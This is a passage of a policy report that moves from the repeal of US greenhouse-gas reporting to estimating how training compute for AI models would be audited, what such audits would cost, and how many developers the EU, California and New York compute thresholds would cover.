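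Oil and gas companies also asked the EPA to keep the programme, but privately pressed it to loosen the part that covers them. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), published by the climate news site DeSmog, describes this campaign using documents released under freedom of information law. The companies objected to a 2024 revision of the rules for counting methane. One consultant predicted that it would multiply some companies' reported emissions by four to ten, and another put the increase at about 16 per cent. An analyst at a trade meeting in 2023 had called the revision a "major PR headache". The new method would raise the reported figures even if no more gas escaped, so a regulator can't treat an industry's support for a reporting programme as evidence that the programme's methods are sound.

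People who use the data have begun looking for substitutes. Lyon (2026), in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, reported for the Environmental Defense Fund that the EPA failed to publish its separate national inventory of greenhouse gases two years in a row, and that researchers at the University of Maryland produced one instead. A university can estimate national totals from fuel statistics, but it cannot make a refinery hand over its records.

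States do have that power, but Beveridge & Diamond found at least nine state programmes that draw on the federal regulation. California, New York and three others refer to a fixed version of it, so their rules would survive a repeal. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities refers to the federal methods without naming a version and could become unworkable. Colorado's rules are legally safe, but the state relied on the EPA's online reporting tool, which is now out of date for most reporters. By July 2026, Colorado had finished only one of the forms it needs to replace the tool.

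Repeal might increase paperwork for companies that operate in several states. New York adopted its own reporting rule in December 2025, partly as a safeguard against federal cuts, and Iowa and Missouri are challenging it in court. The rule measures each gas's warming effect over 20 years, while the federal programme and California use 100 years. Methane breaks down fairly quickly, so it counts for about three times as much under New York's method. A company with identical methane leaks in New York and California would have to report a different total in each state.

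The federal duty to report remains in force, but the EPA has postponed the deadline for 2025 emissions twice. Reports were originally due on 31 March 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to 30 October, and on 8 October the EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027. The agency said the delay would give it time to consider comments and let companies benefit from any changes it makes for 2025. Companies may therefore have spent a year collecting data they will never have to submit. The EPA had not issued a final repeal by early December 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond expect years of litigation if it does.

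For oil and gas companies, the proposal would restart reporting with 2034 emissions, the year the methane charge begins. Federal officials would therefore have no recent reports to compare with the first figures used to calculate the charge. California's regulator, by contrast, collects reports from sites before they enter its carbon market.

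## What an audit of training compute would involve and cost

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and over the whole run the chips reach 40 per cent of that peak. The European Commission (2025) gives developers this formula for the total:

training compute = number of chips × duration × peak speed × utilisation

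Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run used 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP, or about 6.2 × 10^25. That is six times the EU's compute threshold and a little under two thirds of California's. A compute audit would have to establish whether the four inputs are right and whether the developer left anything out.

### Checking the four numbers

| Input | Records that would confirm it | Likely mistake |
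|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | Purchase invoices or the cloud provider's bill, and the list of machines assigned to the job | Counting chips that joined late or failed early |
| 90 days | Start and stop times in the job scheduler, and the dates on saved copies of the model | Ignoring pauses and restarts |
| 10^15 FLOP a second | The manufacturer's data sheet | Using the speed for the wrong number format |
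| 40% utilisation | Logs of how many tokens the chips processed each second | Confusing time spent busy with share of peak speed |

Someone outside the training team usually holds a copy of the first three records, but utilisation appears only in the developer's logs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. The same run would come to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 9.3 × 10^25 at 60 per cent.

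The term "utilization" can mislead because monitoring software often uses it for the share of time a chip is active. A chip can be active 95 per cent of the time while running at 40 per cent of its peak speed. A developer that put 95 per cent into the formula instead of 40 would report 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place itself above California's threshold.

The number format matters because chips handle shorter numbers faster. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally in every format, so the auditor needs to know which format the developer used.

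The auditor can check the result against the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, the rule also gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the auditor should count only those. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Llama 3.1-405B. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allowed for the length of the training texts.

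When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods agree less closely and can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggested that a regulator treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. An auditor with access to the logs could set a much stricter threshold.

Electricity use provides a third check. Even a developer that owns its data centre normally buys power from someone else, so its electricity bill can partly serve the purpose that the gas bill serves at the food factory. Assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would use about 60 gigawatt-hours. The developer would need to explain a bill for half that amount. However, the bill covers the whole site and can't show what the chips were computing.

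### Which compute counts

It is harder to tell which compute to count for an AI model than which gas to count for a boiler. Besides training a new model, a developer's chips run experiments, safety tests and older models, and much of that work feeds indirectly into the new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with examples in an annex.

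| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Training that adjusts the model's parameters, including later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, such as safety evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
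| | Research that only taught the staff something, and failed experiments |
| | Training of helper models, such as those that score answers |

Synthetic data is training text that another model writes. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the total. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same-sized model does both jobs and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60. An auditor who looked only at the training job would miss more than three quarters of the total.

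Experts disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when the data are reusable, partly because a company that buys such data would otherwise have a lower total than one that makes its own. Suppose the developer above also used 5,000 of its chips for 60 days, at the same utilisation, to write private training text. The Commission would count the additional 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough on its own to reach the EU's threshold, but Erben and colleagues would exclude it.

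The exemptions add to the auditor's work. A log of a chip working at 40 per cent of peak doesn't show whether it was training the model or running an exempt experiment, and when a chip handles two jobs at once, its utilisation readings don't separate them. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against exempting particular techniques. Under the Commission's list, an auditor would have to sort jobs by purpose, probably by reading their names and settings and asking the engineers who launched them.

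The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. That margin is four times what the EU accepts for fuel measurement at its smallest emitters, but developers often have to produce the estimate before training ends. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold.

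A 30 per cent margin makes no difference to the worked run. But if a reported figure is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be on either side of 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, is in that range.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

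### What the auditor would do

Some of the work comes once per developer, whatever it has trained:

- Agree on confidentiality terms and set up secure access to the records.
- Learn how the developer records its use of chips, and test whether staff could alter the logs.
- Plan the audit, have a second person review it, and write the report.

Handling confidentiality would take longer than it does at a factory. The size of a model and of its training dataset are trade secrets, and the rule-of-thumb check needs both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent safety audits of AI companies, lists ways other industries handle the problem. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use devices that the company monitors, or divide the work so that no one person sees everything. In mergers, the buyer may appoint a "clean team" that sees sensitive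 files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would be an advantage. A developer might also object to an auditor who works for its competitors.

Other costs grow with the number of things to check. Each training run has its own job records and model settings, and each cluster (a group of linked chips) has its own inventory. Each cloud supplier has its own contract and billing system, and has to agree to release the data. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, may involve several stages with different methods. In sum:

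audit cost = fixed cost + cost per run × runs + cost per cluster × clusters + cost per supplier × suppliers + cost per stage × post-training stages

Training compute doesn't appear in the formula. If the developer had used 40,000 chips in the same cluster, the run would have reached 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the auditor would still have one inventory, one set of start and stop times and one data sheet to read. Checking utilisation would take no more work either, because the auditor would check a sample. If readings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across chips, a random sample of 400 chips gives an average with a standard error of 0.5 points, whether the run used 20,000 chips or 40,000.

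Erben and colleagues noted that a cluster of 100,000 chips suffers a hardware failure about every half an hour, which makes records for individual chips unwieldy. They proposed that regulators instead accept the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

If the developer had instead doubled its chips by renting 20,000 more from a second cloud company, the auditor would have to deal with a new supplier, check a new inventory, and make sure that both halves of the run used the same definition of utilisation. Post-training also increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Few companies publish details of how much compute this takes, and the work may be spread over many short jobs. A modest model with a complicated training history could easily cost more to audit than a huge one trained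 in a single run.

### Runs that nobody declared

An audit can confirm a reported figure without revealing whether the developer trained another model without reporting it. To rule that out, the auditor would have to account for all of the developer's chips throughout the year.

A developer with 20,000 chips has 175 million chip-hours a year, of which the declared run took 43 million. At the same speed and utilisation, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 6.9 million, or 4 per cent of the yearly total. To rule out such a run, the auditor would have to account for at least 96 per cent of the chip-hours. If the developer had 500,000 of the same chips, the hidden run would take 0.16 per cent of their hours. Size does make the audit harder here, because the share of hours that can go unexplained shrinks as the fleet grows.

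Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it technically difficult. They proposed four levels of safety audit. At the lowest, an auditor spends weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, the auditor spends months and sees some records of how the company allocates its compute. They did not expect either level to catch an undisclosed training run. The third level involves several years of continuous access and could catch a major undisclosed run if the compute accounting were good enough. In January 2026, however, they thought such audits might be feasible in early 2027 at best.

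Cloud companies could help, since they know who rents large numbers of linked chips and for how long. But Erben and colleagues noted that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU law is harder to enforce, and that a developer could split its work among several suppliers. They suggested that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud supplier to vouch for its compute figure. This would add little assurance where the developer and supplier belong to the same group. Protecting whistleblowers would cost far less than continuous monitoring and may be the more practical way to find hidden training runs for now.

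### What comparable work costs

Nobody appears to have published a price for an audit of training compute alone. The available figures are for other work.

The most closely related estimate is an official one of reporting costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed US rule, would have required companies to report on large models and computing clusters every quarter. According to *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) by CCIA, a technology trade association, the bureau expected 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. This estimate covers the companies' own time and doesn't include any outside check. CCIA called quarterly reports too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year.

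For audits of safety practices, Brundage and colleagues gave rough figures that they described as very uncertain:

- $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level
- $1 million or more for the second
- several million dollars a year for the two highest

Most of that money would pay for testing models, interviewing staff and examining security. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher. He founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The figures therefore come from an advocate of audits, who had no obvious reason to make them look expensive.

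The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the EU's AI Act. It put the cost of outside evaluation at about €101,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, €138,000 at 10^25 and €410,000 at 10^26, a fourfold rise in cost for a hundredfold rise in training compute. That pattern is an assumption, since the think tank based its estimates on expert interviews and prices in industries such as medical devices. Internal testing and paperwork brought the estimated total at 10^25 to about €980,000.

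US state governments have estimated only their own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analysed a version of the state's frontier AI bill that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the enacted law does not. The state's justice department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and consultants. The committee didn't estimate what an audit would cost a developer. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) predicted that a proposed ballot measure creating a commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on the companies.

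Emissions verification is far cheaper, at an average of £3,925 a year in Talbot's UK survey. Verifiers there follow a detailed rulebook and repeat the same job at many sites. The first compute auditors could do neither, so their fees would probably be higher. Financial audit fees are too high to be a good guide, because a financial auditor examines all of a company's accounts.

### A low and a high estimate

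The estimate below is built from hours, as in the surveys of emissions costs. Every number of hours in it is an assumption.

The low case is a developer that does one training run on a cluster rented from a cloud supplier, followed by two post-training stages. The high case is a developer that does four runs over the year on five clusters, some of which it rents from three suppliers, with three post-training stages per run. In both cases, auditors test the declared figures and don't search for hidden runs.

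| Auditor's task | Low case (hours) | High case (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and secure access | 40 | 150 |
| Learning the record systems | 40 | 250 |
| Planning, review and report | 60 | 200 |
| Training runs | 1 × 60 = 60 | 4 × 120 = 480 |
| Clusters | 1 × 40 = 40 | 5 × 80 = 400 |
| Cloud suppliers | 1 × 20 = 20 | 3 × 60 = 180 |
| Post-training stages | 2 × 20 = 40 | 12 × 40 = 480 |
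| **Total** | **300** | **2,140** |

The hourly rates are based on two salaries in The Future Society's study. A well-paid specialist in testing AI models earned about €425,000 a year, or €250 an hour over 1,700 working hours, and an operations or legal officer earned about €118 an hour. An outside firm would charge more to cover overheads and profit, so the estimate uses $300 an hour for auditors in the low case and $500 in the high case. It uses $150 and $250 for the developer's own staff, and assumes they work half as many hours as the auditors in the low case and the same number in the high case.

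| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | 300 × $300 = $90,000 | 2,140 × $500 = $1,070,000 |
| Developer's staff time | 150 × $150 = $22,500 | 2,140 × $250 = $535,000 |
| Secure room and equipment | none | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$112,500** | **$1,805,000** |

The range runs from about $110,000 to $1.8 million a year. It is wide mostly because the hours differ by a factor of seven; the rates differ much less. The published figures offer a loose check. The price that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of audit falls inside the range. The low case also assumes less than half the staff time that the US government expected its reporting rule to take. That is reasonable for a company with a single run but may be optimistic for a first audit.

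Fixed tasks take 140 of the 300 hours in the low case, or 47 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the high case. A repeat audit in the low case would cost $30,000 less, a saving of about a quarter, if the auditor didn't have to set up access or learn the record systems again. A second rented cluster from a new supplier would add $22,500, while doubling the number of chips in the first cluster would add almost nothing.

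A search for hidden training runs would cost more, but there is no good basis for estimating how much. The only published guide is Brundage and colleagues' figure of several million dollars a year for continuous access.

### The audit as a share of the run

The run in the worked example used 43.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $86 million, and the low audit would add 0.13 per cent to that. The high audit covers four runs, so the table spreads its cost over four runs of the same size. The last row uses Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok-3. All the rows assume the same chips, price and utilisation.

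| Training compute | Chip rental for one run | Low audit | High audit, over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $86 million | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | $639 million | 0.02% | 0.07% |

At the largest scale, either audit would cost a negligible share of the developer's budget. Below the EU threshold, that share rises quickly as runs get smaller. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million in chip rental, and the cheaper audit would add 8 per cent to that.

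Chip prices affect the percentages in the table as much as audit fees do. If newer chips halved the cost of each FLOP, every percentage would double, because the run would become cheaper while the auditor's work stayed the same. The percentages would be lower if the cost of a model included salaries and failed experiments as well as chip rental.

The Future Society's much smaller percentages show how much the result depends on what compliance costs are compared with. It estimated the investment behind a 10^25 model at €234 million, assuming that the developer bought its chips and other hardware outright and paid a year's wages. Its €980,000 of compliance costs came to 0.42 per cent of that investment. They would be 7 per cent of $14 million of rental, treating euros and dollars as equal. Because purchased chips can be reused for the next model, the rental figure is closer to the cost of one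 run, while the investment figure is closer to what a new company would have to raise before it could train anything.

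## How many AI developers a compute audit rule would cover

A rule's total cost, at $110,000 to $1.8 million an audit, and the number of auditors it needs both depend on how many companies are above the compute threshold. Developers seldom publish their compute figures, so most of the counts below start from outside estimates.

### The thresholds in law

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes "frontier model" as a shifting label for AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have tied the label to training compute.

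| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | All: publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents. Above the revenue test: also publish and follow a safety framework |
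| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents; due to take effect in January 2027 |

A developer above the EU's compute threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California, one frontier model is enough to make its developer a "frontier developer". The revenue test there includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory owned by a large group still meets it.

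The Biden administration also required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and later used the same figure to decide which models to put under export controls. The Trump administration withdrew both measures in 2025.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It described 10^26 as a starting point when it backed the California law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a statement made on 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face,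 a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

### Counting the models

Epoch AI keeps the fullest public list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 it had found 33, counting each model once regardless of how many fine-tuned versions followed. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips for a very large training run. They also searched test leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for systems that performed as well as models known to be above that threshold.

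Inflection-2 is the only entry whose figure Epoch AI took directly from the developer's announcement. Eight entries, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips to train at that scale. Another 22 models were probably under 10^25, but the researchers could not rule out that they were above it.

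Two groups have forecast how the count will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed 40 per cent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes, following the 2017 to 2023 pattern, and simulated this a thousand times.

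Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run instead. Epoch AI multiplied expected spending on chips by the computation each dollar buys and the length of the run, and projected that the computation used in the largest run would grow about 4.6-fold a year. It estimated the computation of other models relative to the largest from the historical distribution, with the number of notable models rising 18 per cent a year. A model is notable if, for example, it set a new record, cost over $1 million to train or had over a million monthly users.

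| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not given |

Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations by the start of 2030. The projection is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

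The forecast of how many models would be trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has held up so far. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI found 24. This match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because they set the size of 2024's largest training run to its estimated value. Their check against 2020 to 2023 is weaker evidence, because they fitted the method to data from those years. But by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models, already above the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025.

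The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to check. Epoch AI lists two models above that threshold, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and has since estimated Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest run it knows of. Three models is far short of the 24 to 30 expected by the end of 2026. Much of the gap is due to secrecy. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of all notable models have no compute estimate, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have one.

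Some of the gap is probably real, though. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were under 10^26, a forecast that assumed steady growth in run size would have counted too many. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes the slowdown to a chip shortage and more efficient ways of turning compute into performance, and describes it as temporary.

### From models to companies

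The 33 models came from only 12 companies. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. An auditor would have to review each company's records once but check each training run separately, so the amount of work would depend on the number of companies and the number of models.

The table adds Grok 4 to the list and applies California's revenue test to every threshold. Nine of the 12 companies have revenue in the billions or belong to groups that do. The other three, Inflection, Mistral and the Chinese start-up Zhipu, probably earned less than $500 million in 2025, and the table is based on that assumption.

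| Compute threshold | Known developers | Country | Known developers over $500 million | Likely number in late 2026, with undisclosed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 | US 7, China 3, France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 | 9 (US 6, China 2, Saudi Arabia 1) | 12–30 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | US 2 | 2 | 2–10 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | none | 0 | 0–3 |

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the revenue test excludes nobody, because only rich companies have trained models that large. The test would matter if legislators adopted Anthropic's proposal and kept California's definition of a large developer. The rule would then cover nine of the known developers, up from two, and still exempt the three start-ups.

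Fewer than 12 companies are in the EU's scope. Kumar and Manning note that EU law doesn't reach models that are trained and offered only elsewhere. Without the three Chinese companies and Saudi Aramco, eight would remain. They also doubt whether video generators count as general-purpose AI, but this doesn't change the count, because OpenAI and Google, the two companies with video models on the list, also have language models on it. A company that modifies someone else's model could come under the rules without having trained a large one of its own, which would raise the count.

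### Allowing for runs that nobody has disclosed

The last column of the table is a rough estimate, and the reasoning behind it differs by threshold.

At 10^25, the known list is probably slightly too inclusive and badly out of date. Epoch AI's main database, *AI Models*, grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If every estimate on the list were three times too high, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu would be clearly above the line. Inflection, by its own account, would be almost exactly on it. Companies that have crossed the line since mid-2025 probably at least offset any that Epoch AI wrongly included, so 12 is a reasonable minimum.

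The upper figure is based on how the number of developers has grown with the number of models. At the end of 2023 there were four models above 10^25 FLOP, from OpenAI, Google and Inflection. By mid-2025 there were 33, from 12 companies. Each time the number of models doubled, the number of developers grew by about 60 per cent, because established companies made many of the new models. Applying this rate to Kumar and Manning's intervals for the number of models gives 16 to 28 developers at the end of 2026 and 25 to 52 at the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of about 35 for 2028. The trend rests on only two data points, so these estimates could easily be wrong by half.

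Chips are no longer much of an obstacle to a training run of 10^26 operations for the leading companies. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a run needs about 32,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days, and Transformer cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs. Whether a company has made a run that large is mostly a matter of choice, and McCandlish's statement is a reason to doubt that all of them have. The minimum of two counts xAI and Anthropic. The maximum of ten assumes that the 24 models in the median forecast would be spread among companies in the same way as the models above 10^25.

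McCandlish said "most", so a few Claude models could be above the threshold. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that these were the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series and now thinks that was several times too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, may also be too high.

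Nobody has confirmed a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that its Mythos model took about that much. You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. With 200,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak, it would take about 145 days. Nesov expects around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

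These ranges could be much narrower, because companies already have the figures and could publish them at once, as Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. Regulators may know more than the public does, since EU law requires developers to notify the Commission. Entirely secret training runs affect this count less than they seem to, because a company with a huge unreleased model has probably released another model above the threshold. The count is more likely to miss organisations that never release models, such as trading firms or defence ministries.

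### Lists fixed by agreement

Some lists of companies come from negotiation and involve no compute threshold. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They did so under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

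Counting xAI as part of SpaceX, which now owns it, these are exactly the six American companies in the table with more than 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The seventh, Inflection, stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. So a compute threshold of 10^25 with a revenue test would have covered the same American companies that the White House picked, while a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two of them on public evidence.

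The agreement has gaps that a legal threshold would avoid. It leaves out every foreign developer, and a newcomer joins only if someone invites it. Companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are expected, by the end of January 2027. The reported commitments concern safety, so the auditors may never look at compute figures.

The list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, is a poorer match for the developers a compute rule would cover. The list the Commission published in August 2025 had about two dozen signatories, many of them small European firms that had trained nothing near 10^25 FLOP. Of the 12 developers above the threshold, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed in full, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and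 Meta refused. Signing shows a willingness to follow the code, and small firms had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the size of their models.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security expected 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal. That number is within the range for 10^25, though the proposal also covered owners of large computing clusters.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more companies each year

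The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest run will be a fifth of the largest run's compute in a year and a twenty-fifth in two years.

Kumar and Manning's figures make it possible to say how many models this adds. They found that models in one size band received, in total, roughly ten times as much compute as models in the band ten times smaller. Ten times the compute, divided among runs ten times the size, pays for the same number of runs. Each tenfold band therefore holds about as many new models as the next, and they forecast around 15 a year for the top one. That gives a rule of thumb:

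new models above the threshold each year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ threshold)

If the largest training run used 10^27 FLOP, about 30 new models a year would be above 10^25 FLOP, and about 15 of those would be above 10^26. That is about 15 models for each tenfold range of compute. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate their forecast assumes for AI compute as a whole, it covers about 0.6 of another tenfold range each year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. Their simulations show similar growth, with median additions above 10^25 of 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

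Even if the largest run stopped growing, the count would keep rising by the same number of new models each year. Cheaper hardware also lets more companies afford large training runs. Epoch AI expects the computation that a dollar buys to grow about 1.3-fold a year. If rental prices followed, the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would fall from $14 million to about $6.4 million in three years.

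Counting every company that has ever crossed the compute threshold overstates the yearly audit work, because some, such as Inflection, stop training large models. A law could limit audits to developers that trained or released a model above the threshold in the past year.

A lower threshold would cover many more models. In 2025 there were already at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that some regulatory frameworks use, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable. At the rental price used for the larger runs, training a 10^23 FLOP model costs about $140,000. Even the low estimate of $112,500 for an audit would add 80 per cent to that cost.

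### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold tied to the frontier. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and apply the rule to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast for such a rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. If the rule covered only models within a factor of about three of the largest run, the median would be 6 to 8. They counted 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten for 2020 to 2023, so the number varied from year to year with no upward trend.

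A rule that covered only the few largest models would still cover most of the compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90 per cent of the compute used to train notable released models, and those in the next size band accounted for 8.6 per cent. Training compute is as concentrated among the largest models as emissions are among the largest emitters.

If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, it would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, since Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. On Epoch AI's list, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are above that and Google is right at it. If someone then trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would triple to 1.5 × 10^26, and Meta, OpenAI and Google would fall below it unless they had trained something larger in the meantime.

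One company's decision would thus change its competitors' legal duties, possibly in the middle of a run. The regulator could soften this by fixing the threshold at the start of each quarter and applying it only to runs that begin after that date. It would also need the developer's own figure for the size of the largest run, preferably audited. Outside estimates are too imprecise, since an error of a factor of three would move the threshold by the same factor for everyone.

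Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Using rank avoids part of this problem, because a regulator would need to know the order of the models, and an error would matter only if it changed that order. A rule based on this definition may still cover few companies. Among the 25 models on the 10^25 list with a numerical estimate, the ten largest came from six developers.

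A more basic objection is that a model's danger may depend on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms raise what developers can achieve with the same compute by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could therefore be far more capable than one trained with the same compute today, but a moving threshold would exempt it because other models had grown larger. This would be a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it, as Anthropic proposes, and pay for more audits.

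The LessWrong user backslashN was more pessimistic, concluding from McCandlish's statement that if frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored developers may be close to training dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and estimated that matching the first Fable model would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the latest improvements.

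The EU can raise or lower its threshold without passing a new act. Under California's law, a state agency is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but these would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

### Next to the carbon market

Verifiers hold 94 national accreditations to check the EU ETS's 8,704 installations and its other emitters, or roughly one accreditation for every 93 installations. Some firms may hold more than one accreditation. At the same ratio, 30 AI developers would be too few to support one auditing firm.

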